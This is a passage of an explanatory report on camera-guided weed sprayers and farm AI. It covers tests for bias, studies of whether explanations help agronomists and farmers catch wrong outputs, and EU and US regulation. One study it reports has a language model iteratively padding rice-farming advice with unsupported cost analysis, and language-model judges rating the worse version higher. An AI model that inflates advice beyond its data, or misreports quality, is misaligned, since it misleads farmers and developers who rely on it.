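This test requires only a way to run the system on chosen images or scenes. Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internal values, and the example-based method also needs the training images. The manufacturer has both, but an independent auditor of a commercial sprayer may have neither.

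A model may be biased even if its heatmaps highlight only leaves. It may depend on a cue that is missing from those images, or on something about the leaves, such as their colour in a certain light, that won't be the same elsewhere. A handful of heatmaps also can't show how common a problem is, especially if the developer selected them. Saini and Manikandan chose their example images before calculating any heatmaps, so they could not choose them based on the results. Finding out how many weeds the system will miss in an unfamiliar field requires a test in that field.

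If the developer claims to have fixed a bias, the auditor should repeat the test that exposed it. In the shadow test, the model found 12 weeds only in the photographs with shadows. After the fix, that number should fall to about the number found only in the photographs without shadows. The auditor should also check that the total number of weeds found has not fallen, because a model that missed the same weeds in both sets would pass the first comparison too.

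## Whether explanations help farmers judge when to trust a system

A farmer or adviser usually has to decide quickly whether to act on an output, while developers and auditors can study a model's explanations for weeks. An explanation helps with that decision only if it makes people more likely to follow correct outputs or reject wrong ones. Most of the agricultural studies described below instead asked people how much they trust a system or whether they would use it, and people can report more trust or willingness to use a system without making better decisions.

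### Trust, use and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. It can differ a lot from willingness to use, which is whether they would adopt the system or pay for it. In a 2026 survey of 166 US farmers and ranchers, 48% used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their operations at least once a week, but only 24% fully or somewhat trusted the recommendations for their business (Iowa Capital Dispatch, *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields*). Many used the tools for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as research and drafting. A marketing firm and a market research company ran the survey, which mostly concerned general AI tools, not field machinery.

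Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers have to show people some outputs that the researchers know are wrong. For a choice with two options, such as whether a plant is a weed,

share of correct decisions = a × c + (1 − a) × r

where a is the share of the system's outputs that are correct, c is the share of correct outputs that the person follows, and r is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects. The table shows three invented users of a system that is right 80% of the time.

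| User | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Checks carefully | 95% | 75% | 91% |
| Distrusts the system | 70% | 75% | 71% |

The distrustful user catches as many errors as the careful one but does worse than someone who never checks, because he or she rejects so much good advice. Checking also becomes less useful as the system improves. If the system were right 98% of the time, the careful user would decide correctly 94.6% of the time and would do better by always following it.

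An explanation that makes people more confident in every output would raise the trust they report. It would help distrustful users, but it could lead careful users to accept more errors.

### Agronomists and wrong diagnoses

The most direct evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors comes from a small Portuguese study, Sequeira's master's thesis *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming* (2025). It tested disease-detection software developed with a winegrowers' association. The nine participants included no farmers; seven were agronomists or agricultural engineers, one was a researcher and one was a technician.

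Each participant uploaded photographs of leaves and received diagnoses in three forms: the disease name alone, the name with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and the name with a photograph of a similar case of the same disease. Some of the diagnoses were deliberately wrong.

| | Diagnosis only | With heatmap | With similar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.10 | 5.60 | 5.90 |
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
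| Mental effort (1–9) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
| Participants who liked it best | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Participants felt more confident and trusted the system slightly more with the heatmap, but they still accepted every wrong diagnosis. One participant thought the heatmap showed temperature. Even a heatmap that accurately reflects what the model computed only marks part of the leaf, without showing what the disease should look like there. A photograph of a similar case shows this, so an agronomist can notice when the spots on the two leaves don't match.

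Sequeira suspects that heatmaps encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That may be true, but nobody rejected the diagnosis when it came without a heatmap either, so the results can't show that the heatmap made anyone less critical.

The advantage of similar examples is also uncertain. The 33% could be three people out of nine or one out of three, because the thesis describes its use of wrong diagnoses in two ways. If it was three out of nine, and examples were no better than heatmaps, each of the three would have been equally likely to catch the error with either type of explanation. The chance that all three would catch it with the same type is then 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. Most participants also worked mainly with vines, but two of the three test leaves came from potato and apple, where they may have been less able to spot a mistake.

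The thesis also does not report how many correct diagnoses the participants rejected. If a system is right 80% of the time, rejecting a third of its wrong diagnoses would add 6.7 percentage points to the share of correct decisions. That gain would disappear if the examples also led people to reject one in twelve of the correct diagnoses.

Participants said they would form their own opinion first, use the software as a second opinion and then assess the damage in the field. Several asked for treatment recommendations, which interested them more than how the model had reached its diagnosis.

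### Algorithm aversion

People can also prefer human advice even when an algorithm performs better, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, measured this in a representative sample of 250 German farmers who considered advice on spraying wheat against fungal diseases. For most of them, an AI tool had to outperform a human adviser by 11–30% to be equally valuable. If the two performed equally well, the AI tool had to cost 21–56% less.

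*Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (2025), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, describes the method. Each farmer compared a human adviser with an AI tool three times and used a slider to show how much more he or she would pay for one of them. For each option, the farmer saw a success rate of 85%, 90% or 95%, which was the share of past recommendations that had improved the economic result compared with the farmer's usual practice. Both options required the same data from the farmer and the same waiting time. No money changed hands, so the experiment measured stated willingness to pay.

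The range of success rates makes the headline figure harder to interpret. The AI tool's largest possible advantage was a 95% success rate against the adviser's 85%, a difference of 10 percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms. Any larger figure must come from extending the researchers' statistical model beyond the choices that farmers saw. To outperform an adviser with an 85% success rate by 30%, a tool would need a success rate above 100%, which is impossible. A figure that high probably means that some farmers would prefer a good human adviser however well the software performed.

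Some of this preference may be sensible, although Massfeller and colleagues treat it as a cognitive bias. Most farmers in the sample reported good or excellent experiences with their adviser over the previous five years and rather bad ones with older, non-AI decision tools. The researchers also suggest that farmers fear a tool won't account for the particular conditions on their land. That fear is well founded for camera systems. Weed detectors often lose much of their accuracy in a new field, so a farmer who hears that a tool was right 95% of the time elsewhere has good reason to expect less at home.

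An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving farmers success rates for both the adviser and the software, measured on their own land. If they still wanted a large discount for the software, bias would be the more likely reason. The German experiment also gave farmers no explanation of the advice. The researchers think a lack of transparency is one likely cause of the aversion, but they did not test whether more transparency would change what farmers would pay.

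### Field checks and editable advice

In *Understanding farmers’ engagement and barriers to machine learning‐based intelligent agricultural decision support systems*, Adereti, Gardezi and colleagues (2022) analysed survey answers from 312 farmers in South Dakota about software that recommends what to do in the field. The farmers rated 13 statements, and their concerns fell under cost, lack of knowledge, lack of confidence, and data security and privacy.

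*Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* (Joosse, 2024) describes four groups of farmers with different concerns. The largest, with 70% of the farmers, worried mostly about security, knowledge and cost, and somewhat less about confidence in the recommendations. Another 22% were highly concerned about all four, 6% worried mainly about security, and 2% had few concerns of any kind.

One of the survey's statements was that the farmer still needed to check the system's recommendations in the field. The survey used it to measure concern about the software, but a farmer could agree with it and still value the software highly. Appropriate reliance requires some checking, unless the system is so accurate that the checks do more harm than good. If a questionnaire treats every check as a sign of low confidence, its results can't show whether a user is careful or distrustful.

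Crop advisers seem to want tools they can check and correct. Researchers asked more than 2,000 certified advisers in North America to choose between AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, data requirements and data ownership. According to the University of Vermont, which took part in the study, cost and control over data were among the strongest influences on their choices. The advisers also preferred tools they could adjust to local conditions, with recommendations they could edit and results they could verify in individual fields.

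The same advisers preferred tools that were easy to use over extremely accurate ones that required a lot of data from the farm. This may be reasonable for someone with little time, but it means a tool's popularity among advisers is weak evidence of its accuracy. The experiment measured advisers' willingness to use the tools, so it does not show whether they would edit the recommendations that needed editing.

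### Which explanations farmers prefer

Two German studies of dairy farming looked at how explanations are presented. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (Girmay and Möhrle, 2025) compared four ways for an imaginary herd-management system to explain why a cow might have mastitis, an udder infection. The formats were a written explanation, a comparison of the cow's measurements with healthy ranges, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a display of her measurements over time. Fourteen farmers rated how clear each format was and how far they would trust a system that used it. Thirteen people from software companies then estimated how farmers would respond. The table gives the median scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

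| Format | Clarity: farmers | Clarity: software companies' estimate | Trust: farmers | Trust: software companies' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Healthy ranges | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Comparison with the herd | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Measurements over time | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The software companies preferred the format showing healthy ranges, but more farmers chose the one showing measurements over time, even though it had the lowest trust score. Girmay and Möhrle could not explain this. Perhaps farmers like a graph of a cow's temperature because they can judge her health for themselves, without having to trust the system's conclusion. If so, they could make good decisions using a format with a low trust score. With only 14 farmers, though, the result could also depend on who happened to answer. Nobody tested whether any of the formats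 helped farmers recognise mastitis.

Farmers also differ in how much explanation they want. *Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (Girmay, Droste and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 40 German dairy farmers and sorted them into five types. About one in six wanted short explanations with little detail. Others wanted to know exactly how the system had reached its recommendation. One type, a quarter of the farmers, wanted moderate explanations for breeding and animal health, where they felt less sure of themselves, but none for feeding, which they knew well.

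People are least able to notice that an explanation is wrong when they know little about the subject, which is also when it makes sense to want one. A farmer who can't tell young pigweed from other seedlings would probably welcome an explanation of the model's answer but have trouble judging it.

The preference for a particular explanation format may not carry over from dairy systems to weed sprayers. A dairy farmer sees the same cow every day and knows what is normal for her, while a sprayer passes each plant only once or twice a season. The gap between farmers and software companies is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how well developers know their customers. Developers of weed sprayers could easily make similar mistakes if they choose explanations without asking farmers.

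### When more explanation makes advice worse

A longer explanation can make the useful part harder to find. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (2025), Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict rice yields in 28 fields on a Japanese farm. They used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each soil, weather and management factor had raised or lowered the predicted yield. A language model turned the resulting chart into advice for farmers. In each of ten further rounds, it wrote code for more analyses and revised the advice to include the results.

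Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility. They read the versions in random order, without knowing which round each came from. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score rose from 3.68 for the original advice to 4.91 after the third revision, then fell to 2.64 after the tenth.

The original advice was vague. For example, it recommended shallow flooding in hot periods but gave no depth. The third revision recommended water 3 to 5 centimetres deep in cool periods and gave temperatures at which farmers should act. Later versions added economic analysis and more and more statistics. The conciseness score fell from a peak of 4.83 to 2.33, while the score for attention to costs rose, even though the dataset contained no cost figures.

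More specific advice is easier to follow, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. The yield model had learned from only 66 records, one for each field in each year, and SHAP describes associations the model found, not what would happen if a farmer changed the water level. A farmer might trust a threshold of 25 °C more than a general warning about cool weather without having a better reason to. The scientists judged the quality of the text, and nobody tried the advice in a field. No farmers took part, so the study did not measure their trust or reliance.

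The scores come from one series of revisions by one language model, so the third revision is not necessarily the best in other cases. The decline is probably a more general problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues also had 14 language models score the advice, and the models rated the final version higher than the original, at 5.18 compared with 4.78. A developer who relied on those scores alone would have concluded that ten revisions had improved the advice, but the crop scientists thought the final version was worse than the original.

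### Explanations for sprayer operators

None of these studies involved people who operate weed sprayers, and operators have no time to read an explanation for each plant while the sprayer is moving. The Arkansas field trial reached 11,300 weeds per hectare at the lowest sensitivity, and at that density a 50-hectare field would contain more than half a million weeds.

The operator makes fewer and larger decisions, such as which sensitivity to use, whether to return to broadcast spraying and whether a field needs a second pass, so an explanation would have to summarise many plants. After a test strip, for example, the screen could show a sample of the plants the machine left unsprayed, each beside a reference photograph of the class the model assigned to it. This would extend the vineyard study's use of similar examples to missed weeds. An operator who saw that several of the "soybean" plants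 were pigweed could raise the sensitivity before spraying the rest of the field.

Farmers have more time to check drone maps and stand counts. They can look at a weed map before loading it into the sprayer, or compare a few detected plants with the photograph before deciding whether to replant.

Researchers could test such displays without a sprayer. They might show operators 200 photographs of plants with the model's labels, 40 of them wrong, and give half the operators reference photographs as well. They could then measure appropriate reliance directly by counting the correct labels each group accepted and the wrong ones it rejected. The photographs should come from fields like the operators' own, because a reference photograph of a large, healthy weed may be little help with a seedling with only two leaves.

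### Results in the field

Farmers often judge a machine by its results. Iowa Capital Dispatch reports that 62% of respondents in the US survey said real-world farm results would increase their trust in AI, compared with 30% for the ability to override its suggestions and 27% for transparent data sources. These answers again describe only what would increase trust, but field results are also direct evidence of whether a system works, while an explanation at best shows how the model reached its answer.

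Farmers can judge a system much more easily when they see its results quickly. Joosse reports that farmers have widely adopted automatic steering for tractors but not equipment that varies fertiliser rates within a field. Cost and complexity may explain much of the difference. But a driver can also see immediately whether a tractor is holding its line, whereas the effect of a little more fertiliser in one corner of a field is hard to separate from the effects of soil and weather.

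Weed spraying lies in between. Dead weeds are visible within days or weeks, but a clean field doesn't prove the cameras work well, because the soil herbicide may have stopped most weeds from emerging. Seeds from missed weeds cause trouble only in later years. A farmer who looks at the field once, at the end of the first season, could easily trust a poor detector.

A trial on the farmer's own land gives better evidence, especially if it includes a comparison strip with broadcast spraying. It also avoids domain shift, at least for that field and season. Suppose a farmer marks 40 weeds in each strip before spraying and finds eight survivors in the targeted strip and two in the broadcast strip. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 9% of the time, even if each weed's survival were independent of the others'. One pair of strips can therefore expose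 a very bad sprayer, but detecting a moderate weakness would take several pairs.

### An adviser's word or a guarantee

Farmers who can't run a trial may rely on someone who has checked the system for them. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in Ghana with an app that identifies pests in photographs and drafts advice. Agricultural extension officers, who advise farmers, can correct the drafts. After trying the app at workshops, 36 farmers rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The average was 4.50 for the statement that an officer's check made them trust the advice more, and 4.31 for the statement that they trusted the app's recommendations.

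Li and colleagues conclude that checking by officers is the main source of trust, but the survey can't establish that. It had no comparison group that received unchecked advice, and people tend to agree with statements as appealing as the one it used. The survey shows that farmers liked the idea of an officer checking the advice, but it doesn't show how much checking increased their trust.

The officers' corrections are stronger evidence that checking is useful. Officers reviewed 135 reports during training and made substantial changes to 19, or 14%. In 16 of those, they changed or added details about the choice or dose of pesticide, where a mistake could harm the crop or the farmer. The researchers counted the other 116 reports as correct because the officers had accepted them, but nobody independently checked whether the officers had missed errors.

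Experts can also accept wrong outputs. In the Portuguese study, nobody rejected a wrong diagnosis when it was shown alone or with a heatmap. An adviser who approves a wrong recommendation makes it more credible. Farmers therefore have more reason to trust an adviser who has looked at the field than one who has only read the system's output.

Careful checking also takes time. The 30 officers in the Ghanaian survey supported about 1,480 farmers each on average, although a few very large figures probably inflate that average. At five minutes per report, an officer with that many farmers would need more than 120 hours to check one report from each.

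A farmer does not need to understand a system to benefit from a guarantee. Massfeller and colleagues mention BASF's software for fungal diseases in wheat, which comes with compensation for farmers who follow a recommendation that fails. The compensation reduces the farmer's loss from bad advice and gives the company a financial reason to find out how often its advice fails.

A guarantee supports trust only in the result it covers. John Deere's savings guarantee covers unsprayed acres, but the sprayer also leaves more acres unsprayed when its cameras miss weeds, so the guarantee gives a farmer little reason to believe that the cameras will find them.

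## What regulators check and what they leave unchecked

Few farmers can measure how many weeds a sprayer's cameras miss, so it would help if regulators required manufacturers to measure this. But European Union machinery law focuses on injuries to people, and United States herbicide rules focus on how much herbicide could leave the field.

A driverless sprayer may have two sets of cameras, which European law treats very differently. The front camera is meant to detect people and stop the machine if someone is in the way. The weed cameras point at the ground and control where the nozzles spray. Both can use the same kind of neural network and fail for the same reasons, such as dust, low sun or an unfamiliar field.

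### When a camera is a safety component

The European Union's 2024 AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for AI in a machine to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of the machine or a regulated product in its own right, and product law must require a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale.

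An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The front camera meets the first condition. One of the Commission's examples is a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops the robot.

The weed cameras are meant to save herbicide, so they qualify as safety components only if their failure would be dangerous. The European Commission's online guide *High-risk AI in regulated products* describes a very similar case, in which AI chooses which areas of farmland to spray and could endanger people nearby if it did not account for them. The guide does not count yield forecasting as a safety component, and a stand counter presumably would not be one either.

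In the spraying example, the danger is to a person standing near the nozzles. A missed weed endangers nobody, and the draft guidelines exclude the purely financial loss it causes. Killing a row of lettuce mistaken for weeds is harder to classify, because the guidelines count damage to property as harm. They also count false positives, false negatives and gradual loss of accuracy as failures, so a front camera that missed people in an unfamiliar field would have failed in the legal sense even if every part worked as designed.

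The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes it harder to argue that the risk of crop damage is enough to make AI a safety component. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or performance optimisation does not count as one, unless its failure "would endanger health and safety". The general definition still mentions property, but the exception for health and safety does not. A manufacturer could argue that a weed camera whose failure would damage only the crop is now excluded, and an authority could reply that the general definition still covers it. The Commission wrote its draft guidelines before the amendment, so they do not settle the question.

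### The list of machines that need stricter checks

The second condition depends on the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which lists the machines and components that must go through stricter assessment procedures. The list includes protective devices that detect people and safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but it does not include sprayers.

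| | Front camera | Weed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose is to prevent harm | Yes | No |
| Failure could endanger people | Yes | Possibly, if someone is near the spray |
| On the list for stricter assessment | Yes, if a supplier sells it as a separate device | Apparently not |
| High-risk under the AI Act | Probably, if a supplier sells it as a separate device | Probably not |

The Commission's spraying example therefore covers only half of the test. Weed cameras might be a safety component because of the danger to bystanders, yet not be high-risk because their machine is not on the list.

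The front camera's position is also uncertain. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does, covering only components sold independently. A person-detecting camera that a sprayer manufacturer buys from a supplier fits this definition. If the manufacturer develops the camera itself and sells it only as part of the sprayer, the entry for protective devices may not apply. The camera would then be on the list only if its behaviour was self-evolving. That term clearly covers a system that keeps learning in the field, but it may not cover a network that stops learning before the machine is sold.

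According to the draft guidelines, machinery law lets manufacturers assess some listed products themselves, without an outside body, if they apply official technical standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The guidelines would still treat the AI in such products as high-risk.

### What changed in July 2026

The original AI Act would have applied its requirements directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The amendment moves machinery to a part of the Act where little more than the classification rule, some rules on real-world testing and the final provisions apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German organisation for occupational safety and standards, gives the publication date as 24 July and describes the machinery change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

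The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a detailed law it adopts under powers given by the European Parliament and the member states. These requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Union justifies the change by citing possible overlaps between the two laws, and says the level of protection must stay consistent with the AI Act.

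| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment, with its new definition of a safety component |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment, which do not include farming |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in machinery law |

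A manufacturer designing a driverless sprayer in December 2026 therefore knows which subjects the AI requirements will cover, but not what it will have to do to meet them. The Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can also block the delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by two more. If the act is late, the front camera will still have to meet the general safety requirements for machinery, but not yet those taken from the AI Act.

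### Tractors

Tractors have their own approval law, Regulation 167/2013. The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors but covers machinery mounted on them, such as sprayers. The same type of person-detecting camera could therefore come under different laws depending on whether it is part of the tractor or the sprayer.

A driverless tractor with a high-risk collision-avoidance system does not have to meet all the AI Act's duties, and it would not have had to before the amendment either. The Act affects tractors mainly through a provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 103*. Under that provision, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes detailed tractor rules about AI safety components.

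This obligation is weaker than the one for machinery. The machinery act must reflect the relevant requirements and has a deadline, whereas Article 103 sets no date by which the Commission must write tractor rules about AI. Until the Commission writes them, the AI Act gives inspectors no direct way to demand information such as the accuracy figures for a tractor's collision-avoidance camera.

### Does a weed detector have to be accurate?

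The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and how the provider measured it. A similar duty would be useful for weed cameras, because companies could no longer advertise an accuracy rate without defining it. But the duty would apply to weed cameras only through the delegated act, and only if they were high-risk. Even then, the delegated act will add health and safety requirements, so it would be more likely to address spray near people than missed pigweed.

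Two general requirements in the Machinery Regulation come closer to covering how well a weed sprayer works. One is that machines must be "fit for their function", and a sprayer that missed most weeds arguably would not be. But this phrase is part of a rule about operating machines without putting people at risk, so an authority would probably struggle to use it against a sprayer that was harmless but ineffective.

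The other requirement covers only machines that apply pesticides, which must protect the environment as well as people. Manufacturers must design them to deposit pesticide on the target area and limit losses elsewhere. If the target area is a patch of weeds, spraying the bare soil beside it could count as a loss. The rule is much less useful against missed weeds, because it sets no minimum share of weeds the machine must find. It has traditionally dealt with drift and uneven nozzles, which inspectors can measure without knowing how the cameras work. The official sprayer tests described earlier do not measure weed recognition either.

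Software updates can also go unchecked. The Machinery Regulation treats a change after sale as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not planned it, it creates or increases a safety risk, and it requires new protective measures. An ordinary update to a weed detector meets none of these conditions, so the manufacturer would not have to repeat the assessment of the machine even if the new version found 20% fewer small weeds.

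### Does a machine have to explain itself?

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as a refusal of credit. This right applies only to decisions based on the sensitive uses that the Act lists separately, and spraying plants is not one of them.

The ergonomics section of the Machinery Regulation comes closer to a duty to explain. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt a self-evolving machine with some autonomy to communicate its planned actions to operators in an understandable way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This rule may not apply to weed cameras if they run a fixed model between updates.

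Where it does apply, a short message would probably be enough. The screen might show that the machine is stopping because a person is ahead, or that it is switching to broadcast spraying because dust covers a camera. The operator can act on either message at once. The wording doesn't require a heatmap or a reason for each plant, which seems sensible given how little heatmaps helped the agronomists in the Portuguese study.

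### What an inspector could find out

The duties on transparency, logging and human oversight are more useful to an inspector than to a farmer. Suppose a driverless sprayer has injured a worker, and the delegated act has carried over the AI Act's requirements in full. The technical documentation should show how and in what conditions the manufacturer tested the front camera. If all the tests were on bare soil and the accident happened in tall corn, the inspector would have a likely cause.

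The logs would show when the camera detected someone and how the machine responded, but not every failure. Suppose they record 40 stops in a season, and stored images show a person in 36 of them. The inspector can calculate the camera's precision, which is 90%, but not its recall, because the log has no entries for people the camera missed. Finding those cases would require continuous video, accident reports or a separate test.

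Showing with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a miss, by the 3/n rule. Manufacturers can run that many trials with dummies and recorded scenes, but an inspector visiting a farm cannot. The inspector would have to rely on the manufacturer's documentation and check whether the trials were independent.

Some of the Machinery Regulation's logging rules do not depend on the delegated act. Control systems must keep, for five years, a record of the safety software versions installed after sale. Self-evolving machines must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. An inspector could use the version record to find out whether an update preceded an accident. A farmer with an unusually weedy field could not count on a similar record for the weed detector, because its software is not normally safety software.

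The Machinery Regulation also allows national authorities to demand source code or programming logic if they need it to check that a machine meets the safety requirements. This is more useful for an ordinary program, where an inspector can read the rule that stops the machine, than for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, and a file of millions of these numbers does not obviously fit that definition. An inspector would need to run the network on chosen images to test it.

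Human oversight works differently for the two sets of cameras. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the association of European farm machinery manufacturers, explains that an autonomous machine may have a human supervisor, who must receive information and alerts from it and be able to stop and restart it. This is realistic when a machine has stopped in front of an obstacle, but individual spraying decisions happen too fast for a supervisor to intervene. Oversight of weed detection therefore has to work through the operator's larger decisions, such as how sensitive to make the system.

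Manufacturers must also make it possible for users to test safety functions where applicable, and must supply any special equipment and instructions needed. A farmer could therefore expect a way to check that the front camera still stops the sprayer. This right could serve as a model for weed detection, although the law does not clearly require a similar test kit for the weed cameras. Such a kit might contain the kind of markers and dye that researchers use in field trials.

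### Arguments for narrower and broader rules

Manufacturers argued for narrow rules before the Commission wrote its guidelines. In a position paper, CEMA (2024) warned that broad definitions of "high-risk" and "safety component" could force manufacturers to get costly and redundant third-party certification. The association wanted them to be allowed to certify their own machines based on a thorough risk assessment. It argued that farm AI mostly works in low-risk rural settings, and that too much regulation would slow innovation and raise costs for farmers.

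The July amendment met part of this demand, because machinery manufacturers will have one main set of AI requirements instead of two. The narrower definition of a safety component also makes herbicide-saving software less likely to count as high-risk.

CEMA's argument about rural settings is stronger for some functions than for others. Few people walk through a soybean field, so a front camera there has fewer chances to miss someone than a similar camera on a city street. But a large sprayer can kill someone, and the people most likely to be near it are farm workers, who may be crouching, partly hidden by the crop or servicing the machine. Because encounters are rare, dangerous faults may also take years to appear in accident statistics, which makes testing before sale more important.

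For weed cameras, the case against compulsory certification is stronger. The buyer bears most of the loss, can choose another machine and can run a trial. Keeping certification up to date would also be expensive, because manufacturers change the software often and results in one field may not apply to another. The main arguments for certification are that buyers cannot easily judge a machine's performance, and that seed from missed weeds can spread resistant plants to neighbours who had no say in the choice of sprayer.

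Requiring manufacturers to publish test results would address much of this problem and cost less than certification. They would have to report the share of weeds their machines reached, by size and species, but no authority would have to decide what share was good enough. A farmer with heavy pigweed could then choose differently from one with a few large thistles.

Others would like the AI Act to cover more of the food system. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food. Other EU laws let member states designate major food distributors and industrial processors as critical entities, and impose cybersecurity duties on such businesses. It seems inconsistent to require a large distributor to protect its computers from attack but not to require similar care with the AI that runs its warehouses.

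This argument supports stricter rules for AI in large warehouses and processing plants more than for AI on farms. The EU categories cover distribution and industrial processing, so adopting them in the AI Act would not extend it to weed sprayers. A failure in weed detection would threaten food security only if many farms depended on the same software and an update made it fail everywhere at once. John Deere's system is used on millions of acres, so a faulty update could affect a lot of land. But farmers would often see the surviving weeds within weeks, and many could return to broadcast spraying. The risk would be greater if farms had replaced their ordinary sprayers with machines that could not broadcast.

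The environment is the stronger reason to look beyond human safety. The AI Act's safety-component test refers to people and property, not to wildlife or water, so a sprayer that wrongly treated a strip of wildflowers might cause no harm that counts under the test. The pesticide requirements in machinery law cover some of this harm, but they apply to the machine as a whole and were not written with AI in mind.

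### American credit for spraying less

In the United States, targeted sprayers can help farmers meet rules that protect endangered species. Under the Herbicide Strategy, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed in August 2024, growers who use certain herbicides may need to earn points for measures that reduce runoff. They may need up to nine points, depending on the herbicide and the place. Growers can earn points by planting cover crops or grass strips that slow water, for example, or by treating only part of a field.

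Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues estimate in *Opportunity Costs to Consider when Adopting See & Spray™ Technology* that a grower using John Deere's system could expect to earn at least two of these points 96% of the time, at least three 79% of the time and four 44% of the time. See & Spray could therefore provide a substantial part of the total, but a grower who needed nine points would still have to take other measures.

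The estimates appear to depend only on how much of the field the machine sprayed. Deere gave the researchers results from about 16,000 commercially treated fields. In soybean, the machines sprayed 46% of the area on average, and half of the fields were between 25% and 66%. If that range is the middle half, three quarters of the fields had at most 66% of their area sprayed, and that share is close to the 79% chance of earning three points. The 44% chance of earning four points would correspond to spraying about 40% of the field or less. Both chances would fit a scale that gives three points for leaving 30% of the field unsprayed and four for leaving 60%.

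The factsheet gives no count of the weeds the machines missed in those fields, and the estimates do not depend on one. A sprayer would receive the same points for leaving ground unsprayed whether the ground had no weeds or the machine failed to detect them.

In some cases, the less accurate sprayer would earn more points. Suppose two machines treat identical 100-acre fields. Sprayer A reaches 95% of the weeds and sprays 45 acres, while Sprayer B reaches 70% and sprays 38. On the scale above, Sprayer A would earn three points and Sprayer B four. Sprayer A's operator could gain a fourth point by lowering the sensitivity, although Avent and colleagues warn that the machine will then miss small weeds.

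Narrower nozzles are a better way to earn the extra point. According to the same factsheet, they can reduce the sprayed area by 25%, which would bring Sprayer A down to about 34 acres without changing what its cameras detect. The narrower spray might hit slightly fewer of the weeds the cameras miss. Better soil herbicides would also reduce the sprayed area, though these can run off too.

Area is still a reasonable basis for the credit. The EPA wants to keep herbicide away from protected plants and animals, and herbicide that stays in the tank cannot wash into a stream. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a patch went unsprayed because it had no weeds or because the cameras failed.

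The difference matters if the missed weeds lead to more spraying. Suppose the grower with Sprayer B has to broadcast the same dose over the whole field three weeks later. The two passes would treat 138 acres, three times as many as the single pass with Sprayer A. If growers could claim credit for the first pass alone, the one who used more herbicide would earn more points. Counting all applications in a season would prevent this, but it would not account for problems in later years, such as a larger seedbank or herbicide resistance. Regulators could reduce that risk by giving full credit only for sensitivity settings at which the sprayer has hit a minimum share of weeds in independent trials.

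### European satellite checks of farm subsidies

The European Union does require regular quality checks for another type of farm vision, the satellite monitoring of subsidy claims. Many EU farm subsidies depend on how much land a farmer has and how the farmer uses it. National paying agencies check claims with an area monitoring system, in which software analyses repeated images from the EU's Sentinel satellites. The system can help them check whether a parcel carries the declared crop or whether a farmer has mown a meadow.

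Regulation (EU) 2021/2116, as adopted in 2021, requires each member state to assess the quality of this system every year, report the results to the Commission and correct any deficiencies. Nobody has a comparable annual duty to measure how well commercial sprayers recognise weeds.

Satellite checks are easier to assess in some ways. A field of wheat stays in place for months, so an inspector can visit a sample of parcels and compare the crops with the software's results, whereas a weed seedling may be dead a week after the sprayer passes. The satellite system also has many images of each parcel from the same season.

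The difference in the rules probably has more to do with who loses money. If the satellite software accepts a false claim, the public pays a subsidy it does not owe, and if it rejects a correct one, a farmer may lose money they are owed. Governments therefore have a direct interest in both kinds of error. When a sprayer misses a weed, the farmer bears the first loss and has to seek compensation under the contract or liability law.

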